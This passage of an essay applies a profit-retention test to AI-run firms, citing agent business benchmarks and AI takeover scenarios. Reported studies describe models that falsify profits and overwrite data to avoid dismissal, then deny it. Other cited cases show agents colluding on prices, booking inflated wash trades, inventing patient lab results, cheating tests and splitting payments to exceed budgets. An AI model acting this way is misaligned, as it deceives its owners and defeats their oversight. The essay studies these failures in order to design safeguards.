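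Closing failed projects is better evidence than promising to close them, because closing them is hard for managers. Jensen writes that shutting plants causes managers personal pain and interrupts their careers, so they usually resist for as long as other businesses can cover the losses. General Electric is one of his exceptions. Between 1980 and 1990 it reduced its workforce of 402,000 by 104,000 through layoffs and sales of divisions, without being forced by a crisis. It finished fourth in his ranking, with a gain of almost $30 billion over the benchmark. GenCorp's Texas plant shows why one closure isn't enough evidence, since the company went on investing in the same crowded industry.

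The timing of closures matters too. General Mills took more than ten years to change its strategy, while companies under pressure from investors usually did so within three. Meta has begun to cut back on virtual reality and will release new devices only when it has "major breakthroughs," according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). It still plans to sell $1,300 virtual reality glasses in spring 2027. If the change reflects a judgment that earlier headsets failed, it came after most of the $101 billion had been spent. An owner should still judge the next $15 billion by what it is likely to earn, since stopping now would not recover the earlier spending.

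Managers who own shares lose money alongside other shareholders when an investment fails. When General Dynamics' board appointed Anders, it tied bonuses to increases in the share price. The company, then worth about $1 billion, created $3.4 billion of value in just over two years. This is encouraging, but the company also had a new chief executive and a new strategy, so nobody can tell how much the bonuses contributed. Such bonuses also reward managers when investors pay a higher multiple of earnings, even if that happens because the whole market is rising.

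Zuckerberg's large holding has not kept Reality Labs from losing money. A founder who believes in a project may keep funding it even at great personal cost. Voting control also matters separately from wealth. In its October filing, Meta warned that Zuckerberg's voting power could fall to about 53% if he had to sell shares to pay a proposed California tax, and it planned a new class of nonvoting shares that he could sell instead. Meta's case fits the finding by Gugler and colleagues that very large managerial holdings are associated with worse investment.

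Raising money from outside is a useful sign because the company has to persuade someone who can refuse. Jensen compared large companies with the American venture capital industry, which invests other people's money in young companies. Venture investors put in $27.8 billion from 1980 to 1990, less than General Motors spent on research alone. The companies that went public in that period were worth about $60 billion, which put the industry at least $17 billion ahead of the 10% benchmark. The estimate is rough because it includes some companies funded before 1980 and leaves out those that had not yet gone public. Even so, there is a large contrast with General Motors, which could pay for most of its projects from its own cash.

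Outsiders can also be wrong. Investors were eager to finance Amazon shortly before its shares fell by 93%. Outsiders may also be judging something other than the project. Meta raised $24.9 billion from lenders in the second quarter of 2026, but those lenders expect repayment from its advertising profits whether or not its glasses sell. Outsiders' willingness to provide money is more informative when they can be repaid only from the project, or when they buy shares in a young company with no other business.

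### How far one sign can carry an owner

None of these cases shows how often each sign appears in good and bad companies, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 10% of companies that go many years without paying their owners are sound, meaning that their retained dollars will eventually create at least a dollar each. Suppose also that a certain sign, such as closing failed projects promptly, appears in 80% of sound companies and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 companies:

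| | Sound | Not sound | Chance that a company is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Companies with the sign | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Companies without it | 20 | 720 | 3% |

A company that shows the sign is three times as likely to be sound as the average company. Even so, more than two-thirds of the companies that show it are wasting money, because unsound companies are so common that the fifth of them with the sign outnumber the sound ones. An owner learns more when the sign is absent, since only about one in 37 companies without it is sound.

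The starting figure matters as much as the sign. If 40% of the companies were sound, a company with the sign would have a 73% chance of being sound. We can't tell from Bessembinder's results which starting figure is right, because they cover all listed companies and measure them against a lower standard than the required return.

A second sign helps if it is independent of the first. If it also appears in 80% of sound companies and 20% of the others, then 64 sound companies and 36 unsound ones show both, and the chance that a company with both is sound rises to 64%. But signs tend to come together. A persuasive founder may own many shares, attract outside investors and publish ambitious targets, all because of the same confidence. Suppose that among companies with the first sign, the second appears in 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the others. Then 72 sound companies and 108 unsound ones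 show both, and the chance is only 40%.

Reinvestment can still be worthwhile when a company with the sign has only a 31% chance of being sound. If sound companies create $3 for each retained dollar and the others create 50 cents, the 260 companies with the sign create an average of $1.27. An investor who owns a little of all of them should be happy for them to keep their profits, but one with most of their savings in a single company has a 69% chance of losing half of every dollar it keeps.

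Signs may also lose their value once managers know that owners look for them. If half of the unsound companies learned to show the sign, 450 of them would show it alongside the 80 sound ones, and the chance that a company showing it is sound would fall to 15%. A company can easily publish targets or close one small project. Faking several years of profit from older projects is much harder, and so is persuading lenders to finance a weak project that must repay them from its own earnings.

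## What AI agents have done with a business, and what writers fear from AI-run firms

Since 2025, researchers have given AI agents small businesses to run, some simulated and some real. An AI agent is a system that carries out a long task with little or no help, for example by emailing suppliers, placing orders and setting prices. The trials are an early record of how AI uses a company's money, but the researchers scored agents for earning or holding money, not for handing it to an owner.

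### Simulated vending machines

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether language models could keep running a simulated vending machine for a long time. The individual tasks were easy, but the models often did worse as the simulation went on.

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, later released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. It finds suppliers through internet searches and negotiates by email. Some suppliers ask unreasonable prices, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* defines the score as the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

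In another version, called the Arena, several agents run competing machines. Andon Labs reported a trial in July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls this a record and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercut them. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers.

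The agent lied to suppliers and competitors. A false report to the owner would not have raised its score, which is the balance in the simulation rather than a figure the agent reports. Still, the balance may overstate what a real owner would have gained, because price-fixing is illegal in many countries and a real company might later have to pay fines that a year-end balance leaves out.

The scoring rule also discourages payouts. Suppose an agent has $6,000 after six months and needs only $1,000 to keep its one machine stocked. It earns another $5,000 in the second half of the year.

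| | Keeps the spare $5,000 | Pays it to the owner in July |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's balance in December | $11,000 | $6,000 |
| Cash the owner has received | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The agent that kept the money would rank far higher, although the spare $5,000 went unused for six months. An owner who could earn 8% a year elsewhere would be about $200 better off with the July payment. The rule also ignores unsold stock, so an agent can raise its score by letting the machine run empty in the last weeks of the year. A high score shows that an agent can collect money, but not that it would stop when the owner had a better use for it.

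Newer simulations cover larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of a supermarket, an online shop that sells abroad, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It reports that the main measure of an agent's performance in these simulations is still the total money it makes, which gives little insight into why it succeeds or fails. One of them, Business Arena, also traces gains and losses to particular actions. This is more useful to an owner, for the same reason that it helps to track each year's spending separately.

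### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent nicknamed Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office as part of Project Vend. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius's instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

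Claudius lost money. Anthropic writes that employees goaded it into selling products at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes. Particle's *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and made up an account on the payment service Venmo. A shop that directs payments to a nonexistent account can record sales without receiving any money, so its owners would need to compare its sales records with its bank statements before trusting its profit figure.

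In the second phase, Claudius used newer models and could look up its stock and customer records. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash set goals and approved strategies. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The models, tools and management all changed, so the improvement doesn't show that one AI system can control another's spending.

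AllMind's *Project Vend* reports that at one point in the trial the business had reached $2,649.20, or about 18%, of its $15,000 target for the third quarter. By the end of the phase, it had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations, so an owner couldn't tell from it whether each new machine had earned back its cost.

The agents also remained easy to exploit. Andon Labs helped set up a similar machine for *The Wall Street Journal*, and it went bankrupt after the paper's reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

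### Real shops and new companies in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. *World's first AI store manager* says Luna received $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, buy from suppliers and hire staff. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and it ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). In September, a Slashdot headline said the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The post linked to an SFGate article about a visit to the shop.

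At the bakery's required return of 8%, the shop would have to earn $8,000 a year indefinitely to justify the $100,000. But AI Directory reports that Andon Labs calls the shop a controlled experiment and does not expect it to make money. If its owner mainly wants research results and publicity, a loss doesn't prove that the money was wasted.

Andon Labs also gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) described business as booming after two weeks, which doesn't show how well Mona spent the café's money. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Like the bakery's useless oven, the eggs would count as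 an asset in the accounts until somebody wrote them off.

The most recent trial gave agents more freedom. In Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They received no human help.

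All 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, $65 of it spent on advertising, and it made no sales at all. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for individual businesses, including these eight:

| Business | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
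| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |

The four businesses that sold something lost an average of about $230, and the four that sold nothing lost $56. Measuring profit over only 77 hours favors an agent that does very little. An agent that returned each $1,000 on the first day would have beaten all three models, and its owner would have been better off too, unless some of the businesses later succeed. They still could, since a new company usually has to pay for advertising and a website before it has many customers, so early losses are weak evidence of how it will do.

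Project Vend's bankruptcy rule gives an agent a reason to hoard cash, because every dollar it pays an owner brings its balance closer to zero. Ranking agents by profit gives them no direct reason to hoard, as long as the scorer doesn't count a payout as a loss. To test whether an agent pays its owner when it should, a trial would have to include an owner who can use the money elsewhere, and score the agent on how much the owner ends up with.

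These businesses were tiny, and most of the real ones lost money. The writers discussed next worry instead that AI could run companies so well that people hand over most of the economy to it.

### Christiano: investors who own everything and control little

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, and goals that people can't measure fall behind. For example, AI might increase someone's wealth on paper without increasing their effective control over resources. In this scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use their profits to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

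The one-dollar test measures wealth on paper. In Christiano's first scenario, each retained dollar could add far more than a dollar to a company's market value, and companies could even pay generous dividends. Suppose an owner receives $1 million and asks an AI adviser to fund a clinic. If the adviser sends convincing reports about a clinic that treats almost nobody, the owner has gained little from the money. So if owners cannot see what their money buys, cash payouts are not good evidence that a company serves them.

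His second scenario is about systems that try to expand their own influence, which he compares to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such a system would perform well in training, since good results are a way to gain influence. It would make money for its owners at first, but once they could no longer stop it, an automated company might "just take the money and run."

In that case, years of good investments and regular dividends would be weak evidence of what the company would do once it no longer needed its owners. The amount it had retained would also matter, because the company could take that money. One reason for hope, according to Christiano, is that developers build AI by gradually modifying systems that already work, so they might get systems that do roughly the right thing before any are clever enough to fake it.

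Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), written mainly about a later paper, contains a strong reply to the slower scenario. The scenario needs somewhat misaligned AI, which doesn't quite do what people want but doesn't deliberately sabotage them. Davidson doubts that this state would last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. If those systems were aligned enough to help, they would make later systems better, and owners could get honest advisers. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI seeking power.

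This reply is persuasive if owners want honest advice and can recognize it. Davidson admits the middle state might persist anyway and suggests that people might come to prefer AI that plays down bad news. Investors already have a similar choice between a company that reports its failures and one that hides them behind a profitable core business.

### Critch: companies that produce for each other

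In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a story in which no single AI system takes over. Software that recommends more profitable decisions gradually replaces managers, including some chief executives. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies.

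Each company's goal is roughly to maximize production in its industry. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even the board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with their own survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

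Critch's story implies that companies would retain nearly all their profit, since a company that reinvests everything can outgrow one that pays some out. Suppose two companies earn 20% a year on their capital, and one retains all its profit while the other pays out half. After 25 years the first is 95 times its original size and the second is 11 times.

But growing more slowly doesn't have to make the second company's owners poorer. If they also invest their dividends at 20%, they end up just as rich as the first company's owners. A company that pays out its profit can also sell new shares to fund a good project, as Miller and Modigliani showed. The owners have a problem only if the first company becomes so large that it can refuse to pay them.

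Christiano asked Critch why a company would maximize production at all if its AI systems were trying to benefit its shareholders. Such a company would still automate, trade and invest heavily, but it would eventually pay the proceeds to its owners. In his view, an AI that takes someone's resources and won't return them on request is plainly misaligned, even if its board is happy with it from day to day. By that standard, refusing a reasonable request for a payout would be a warning sign.

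He also argued that competition would only slowly reduce the influence of those who pay out more. In his example, most people save 99% of their income and one saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the lower saver's share would have fallen by about half. If everyone earns the same return, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, someone who spent a little more on human needs would lose very little influence over a very long time.

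Critch answered that boards would give up control in small steps. At first an automated chief executive checks in with its board regularly. The board finds these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up control, but they fail to reach an agreement. The AI obeys its instructions throughout, yet it makes more and more trade-offs that the board would have rejected.

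Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about how much keeping humans in control holds a company back. Christiano's arithmetic is convincing that paying owners does little harm, because a company that keeps 95% of its profit can grow almost as fast as its rivals. It is less informative about the harm from waiting for human approval. If a company loses most of its deals while the board meets, the board may give up its meetings long before the company stops paying dividends.

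### Kulveit and colleagues: an economy that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies serve people largely because they need them as workers and customers. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their main source of income, and AI systems would make more of the decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would probably lose to competitors that didn't.

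The paper describes two outcomes. In the milder one, which it calls relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, partly because they own capital, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Almost all activity might eventually go into things like building computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to people. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities.

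Retained profits could look well spent in both cases. Suppose a company retains $500 and its market value rises from $1,000 to $2,000, a gain of $2 per dollar retained. If the prices of food, housing and energy triple in the meantime, the owners' holding buys a third less of them than before. The one-dollar test measures value in dollars, so its result would need to be adjusted for the prices of things owners need.

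Davidson's main objection is that the paper doesn't explain how people would stop receiving income from their capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition from new AI systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners would not need to supervise the work, because they could let capable AI invest for them. Davidson expects wealth to become concentrated among a few people, but not to leave human ownership altogether.

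That is a serious gap in the paper's economic argument, and it matters a great deal for retained earnings. As long as shareholders can make companies pay them, growing profits make them richer, however few workers the companies employ. But the objection holds only if legal ownership still gives people that power. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes that it will, while accepting that people could live well from capital alone. One of the paper's authors has also pointed out, in answer to a similar objection, that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do.

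Even if shareholders keep their ownership rights, most people own few shares, and the shares they own may not be in the companies that gain the most. Bessembinder found that a small number of companies produce much of shareholders' total gain. If a few AI-run firms produce most future gains and never sell shares to the public, ordinary investors may get none of those gains.

The pace of change matters too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine uninterrupted AI progress with a gradual loss of human power. If the resulting disruption slowed AI progress, people would have longer to react. Davidson also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and use AI to help fix it.

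Davidson nevertheless describes a version of the threat that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, people come to accept AI systems that sometimes pursue their own aims, and they ignore warnings about where this leads. A few cautious investors keep their money in shares and rely on AI they know is misaligned, because they can't keep up otherwise. They keep some control for a while, but they are a shrinking minority, and a growing part of the economy goes to activity that no person values.

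## Applying the test to a firm run by AI

Lawmakers have begun drafting rules for companies run by AI. In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill that would create a legal category for them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). In Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, a draft bill dated 2 June would establish the "artificial intelligence company," or AIC (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026). No one had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

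No AI-run firm has yet operated long enough for a five-year check, so predictions of how the one-dollar test would work on one must rest on experiments with AI agents, frauds at ordinary companies and these draft laws. The test needs an honest count of the dollars retained, a fair measure of the value gained, a required return, a deadline, and owners who can collect. The safeguards suggested here for each requirement are inferences from that evidence, and nobody has tried them together at a real firm.

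### Counting the dollars retained

In an ordinary company, managers prepare the accounts and an outside auditor checks them. Managers who lie can go to prison, and a large fraud usually needs help from several people, any of whom may report it. In an AI-run firm, a single system might record the sales, pay the bills and write the report to the owners.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar job to four AI models released in 2025. Each model read a simulated company's financial files, calculated the year's profit and reported it to the board. The instructions warned that the company would dismiss the model after consecutive losses, and made clear that its work might go unchecked. All four models reported the two profitable years correctly. For the three years with losses, they gave a false profit in 31 of 60 reports, and they overwrote the raw data 23 times.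 Three of the four later denied changing the data, even when the researchers pointed to the evidence.

Lu and colleagues infer that the models were trying to preserve themselves, but the models might instead have taken the warning as a hint about what the board wanted to hear. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that an owner shouldn't rely on records the AI can edit.

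A firm can pass the test by reporting too much profit or too little. Suppose it retains $100 and its market value rises by $80, so it fails with 80 cents per dollar. If it reports an extra $10 of profit that doesn't exist, its retained earnings rise to $110, which by itself makes the test harder to pass. But if investors pay $10 for each dollar of yearly profit, its market value rises by another $100, and it passes with $180 ÷ $110, or $1.64. If it instead wrongly records $40 of its profit as computing costs, and investors notice the error so that its market value still rises by $80, it passes with $80 ÷ $60, or $1.33.

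Two firms can also report a profit by trading with each other. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade. In one experiment, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run both roasters and told them to earn $8,000 in 30 days or be replaced. In one run, each roaster sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, although it had cost about $7. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and listed the kilogram it had bought as a $12,000 asset. One then turned down real orders, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first.

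Such trades took place in all three runs. When the researchers reduced the value of unsold stock to recent market prices at the end, the trades took place in only one of three runs. They never took place when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other roaster, because it refused to take part.

Owners could therefore ask an auditor to revalue assets at prices that outsiders have paid, and to look for customers who are also suppliers. The bank should send its statements straight to the auditor. Giving the whole audit to another AI would be risky. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested AI models on the filings of real companies, including some that regulators had punished for fraud. Even strong models had limited ability to combine the figures, the managers' explanations and knowledge of how frauds work.

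### Finding a fair price

A share price is useful evidence because many outsiders have put their own money behind it. An AIC would have no such price. It would have a single owner, either a person or a company, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026). That owner would have to estimate what somebody else would pay for the firm.

Even if a firm's shares trade, the price is easy to distort when sales are rare. Suppose a firm has 100 shares and an outsider last paid $10 for one, which gives a market value of $1,000. If a friendly firm then buys one share for $20, the market value doubles to $2,000.

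The AI agents in the coffee simulation found a similar weakness. The researchers valued leftover coffee at the middle price of recent sales to shops, or at a fixed ceiling if there were none. The two GPT-6 Astra roasters stopped selling specialty coffee to shops before the run ended, then sold their stock to each other at the highest price the valuation allowed. Both recorded a profit without having to write down the value of any stock.

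A more reliable price would come from cash offers for a large part of the firm, made by buyers who don't trade with it and have no connection to its owner. Those buyers would still depend on the firm's accounts. If most of them used the same AI model to read the accounts, they might all miss the same problem, and many offers would be little more reliable than one. This risk is speculative, but it is a reason to look at added profit as well as price.

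### Choosing the required return

The required return includes an allowance for risk, which somebody has to choose. An AI that chose the allowance for its own projects could make a failing project pass the test by describing it as safe.

Owners of an AI-run firm may also lose control of the money altogether, a risk that the usual estimates leave out. Suppose similar firms run by people return 8% a year, and the owners believe there is a 5% chance each year of losing everything in this way. To match that return on average, they need the firm to earn 1.08 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or 13.7%, in each year that they keep control. They need 9.1% if the chance of loss is 1%, and 20% if it is 10%.

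No one has the records to say which figure is right, so the owners should choose the required return themselves before the firm spends the money. They should also check whether the test's result changes under a more pessimistic assumption.

### Setting a deadline

Berkshire's five-year check gave slow investments time to pay off, although one of the failed checks came just before a run of very good years. Five years may be too long for an AI-run firm, because a system that makes thousands of decisions a day could waste the money much sooner. A five-year check would also outlast Delaware's trial, which would expire after 30 months.

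A short deadline gives the firm more reason to manipulate the result. Measures become less reliable once people use them as targets, which economists call Goodhart's law. When Sugiura and colleagues tested agents in 90-day coffee simulations without a target, none traded with the rival roaster or even messaged it. They then gave both roasters 30 days to reach $20,000 of revenue. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two swap their coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with no payment due for 90 days, long after the deadline.

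These conditions were extreme, since the target was higher than any model had reached without a target and the instructions called profit and costs irrelevant. But AI agents have also falsified results in other work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that needed more eligible patients than its screening had found. It replaced the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients with invented ones and called this a data quality correction. When the researchers asked models to judge their own actions in such tests, the models often called them unethical.

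Clearer instructions may help a lot. In the coffee simulation, a single added sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud ended the trades at inflated prices. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar result with programming agents whose tests contradicted the written specification. Five models had cheated in 88% of comparable trials. When one added sentence stated whether the tests or the specification took priority, no model cheated in 280 trials, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

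The owners of an AI-run firm could likewise state that they prefer an honest failure to a false pass. Doing so would take little effort, though nobody has shown that one sentence would keep a firm honest for years. Honest agents can also pursue a bad target. After the warning, the coffee roasters pursued revenue partly by selling below cost, which would have made their owners poorer.

The owners could check again several months after the deadline, when customers should have paid and the inventory should have sold. They should also write down in advance what each year's spending ought to earn and by when. Otherwise the firm can start a new project whenever an old one falls short, and ask for more time.

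### Keeping the power to collect

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out the directors, sue them, or sell to a buyer who will replace them. These powers are often weak in practice, and they work only if the people in charge fear losing a job or money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an old problem in agency law, which covers people who act on others' behalf. Someone who delegates work cannot control every decision without losing the benefit of delegating.

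*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest, and argues that developers should add them. A court can order a disloyal director to repay the company, but an AI system has no money of its own, so owners need ways to stop a loss before it happens.

Delaware's proposal includes some of these. Each AIC would have to keep a log of its activity, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state and the head of the software company Norm Ai argue that giving an AI system a legal identity makes its conduct traceable and creates an entity that can be held liable for damages. Both have an interest in the plan, because the secretary of state would help run the trial and Norm Ai is helping to design it. Their argument is reasonable, but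 a log is reliable only if the AI can't alter it, and suspending a firm doesn't recover money it has already spent.

Owners could also limit the AI's spending, but they would have to enforce the limit on the total. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of AI agents compensated customers from a quarterly budget of $40, and each agent alone could approve payments of up to $20. The teams exceeded the budget in 48 of 60 trials, 47 times through several payments that were each within an agent's limit. A bank that refused any payment that would take spending over the budget would have prevented this.

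### Two firms with the same profit

Even when a firm's accounts are honest, its total profit can be misleading. Two hypothetical AI-run firms, A and B, each invest $100 a year for four years and pay their owners nothing. In Year 5, each earns $24 more than it did before it began investing, a 6% return on the $400 invested. The owners require 10%. At that rate, an extra $24 a year forever would be worth $240, or 60 cents per dollar invested, so both firms appear to fail the test.

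Dividing the Year 5 profit by the year of spending shows a difference.

| Money invested in | Firm A's added profit | Firm B's added profit |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $14 | $6 |
| Year 2 | $8 | $6 |
| Year 3 | $2 | $6 |
| Year 4 | $0 | $6 |
| Total | $24 | $24 |

Firm A's projects may still be maturing. If each $100 it invests earns nothing after one year, $2 after two, $8 after three and $14 a year from then on, that investment is worth about $113 on the day the firm makes it, after discounting for the wait. Firm B's oldest projects are four years old and earn no more than its newest. Unless that changes, each $100 it invests is worth $60.

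A single year's table can't prove that A is maturing. A's Year 1 projects may have earned $14 from the start, and each later group may have performed worse. If the firm's older business has been steady, the yearly totals help distinguish the two explanations.

| Total added profit | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, if its projects take time to mature | $0 | $2 | $10 | $24 |
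| Firm A, if each new group is worse | $14 | $22 | $24 | $24 |
| Firm B | $6 | $12 | $18 | $24 |

A's owners also depend on the later projects doing as well as the first. If a group levels off at $12 a year instead of $14, the $100 invested in it is worth only about $98.

Firm B could make its table look like A's by moving $10 of profit between the groups. It would take $4 from the Year 3 projects and $6 from the Year 4 projects, then credit $8 to Year 1 and $2 to Year 2. To do this, it could charge shared costs to the newer projects or have the newer projects sell to the older ones at too low a price. Total profit would still be $24 and the bank balance wouldn't change, so an auditor who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong.

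People have done this at Archer-Daniels-Midland, an American food processor that told investors its Nutrition division would increase its operating profit by 15% to 20% a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), an order by the US securities regulator, executives had other divisions give Nutrition rebates when it was about to miss its forecasts. Some of the rebates applied to sales already made. One executive disliked the word "rebate" because it made the money sound like a gift, so another called it "risk sharing." In 2021 the rebates came to $20.7 million and raised Nutrition's reported growth from 17% to 20%.

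The company and two executives settled without admitting or denying the findings. The regulator is suing a third executive and accuses him, in SEC's *Vikram Luthar*, of arranging "one-sided transfers of operating profit." The company's shares fell 24% in one trading day in January 2024, when it announced that it was investigating its accounts. Until then, independent buyers had been setting the share price using false figures.

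The scheme at Archer-Daniels-Midland required people in several divisions to cooperate, and some resisted. An executive in a division that had given up profit told Nutrition's president that "the charitable bank is closed." If a single AI system ran every division, there might be nobody to object. Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusals in the coffee simulation suggest owners might do better to have different models, or people, on each side of an internal sale.

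Keeping every year's table would also make the fraud harder. In Year 2, firm B had only one group of projects and reported $6 from it. It can't later claim that those projects began at zero and matured slowly, unless it planned the deception from the start and hid the early profit in its older business. The next year's total is another check. If each firm invests another $100, added profit in Year 6 should be $38 under A's pattern and $30 under B's. B would need another $8 of profit to keep up the pretence.

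Under the international accounting standard IFRS 17, insurers already have to group contracts by date, and can't put contracts issued more than 12 months apart in the same group. Hoogervorst (2020), who chaired the board that sets the standards, explains in *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* that older, profitable contracts could otherwise hide the weaker results of newer ones. Some critics told the board that the rule was expensive, and that dividing profit among years would be arbitrary where customers share risks. The board kept the rule, replying that dividing the profit takes judgment but still gives useful information.

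The critics' objection is stronger for AI-run firms. An insurance contract has a date and a named customer, but an AI-run firm's new projects may use the same computers and serve the same customers as its old ones. The owners would have to set rules in advance for dividing costs between old and new projects, and forbid the firm to change them without permission.

### Ordering a payout

Owners can test their power to collect by ordering a payout and seeing whether the money arrives. Shareholders usually can't order a dividend, because directors decide when to pay one, so the owners of an AI-run firm would need its founding documents to give them that right.

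Suppose the owners of both firms order a $20 payout in Year 5, and each firm funds it by investing $80 instead of $100. If A is maturing, its owners give up projects worth about $22.60 to receive $20, so they lose about $2.60. A 15% tax on the payout would cost them another $3. If A can borrow the $20 for a 3% fee, it can keep its projects and pay only 60 cents plus interest. B's owners gain $8 before tax, because the $20 would have been worth only $12 if B had invested it.

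A demand for cash can uncover a fraud hidden in the accounts. Kangde Xin, a Chinese maker of laminating film, reported about 15 billion yuan of cash and bank deposits in late 2018. Within months it defaulted on 1.5 billion yuan of debt and then missed an interest payment of 55 million yuan, less than 0.4% of the cash it had reported, according to Caixin Global (2019). The regulator found that Kangde Xin's parent company had taken as much as 53.1 billion yuan through a bank account over five years. Caixin Global (2020) reported that the regulator also found the 15 billion yuan to be false.

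Kangde Xin had used the same auditor, one of China's largest, since 2012. The regulator began investigating the company only after it defaulted, and later investigated the auditor too, according to Caixin Global (2019). Other companies with similar accounts also failed to pay. The South China Morning Post reports that Shandong SNTON said it had 4 billion yuan in cash in June 2018 but failed to repay 398 million yuan by late December.

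The lenders in these cases were owed a fixed amount on a fixed date. An owner's order to pay should also specify an amount and a date, and the money should go to an account that the firm doesn't control. A firm that doesn't pay may still be sound, since its cash may be tied up in half-built data centers or its lenders may have to be paid first. But a sound firm should be able to show where the money is and say when it can pay.

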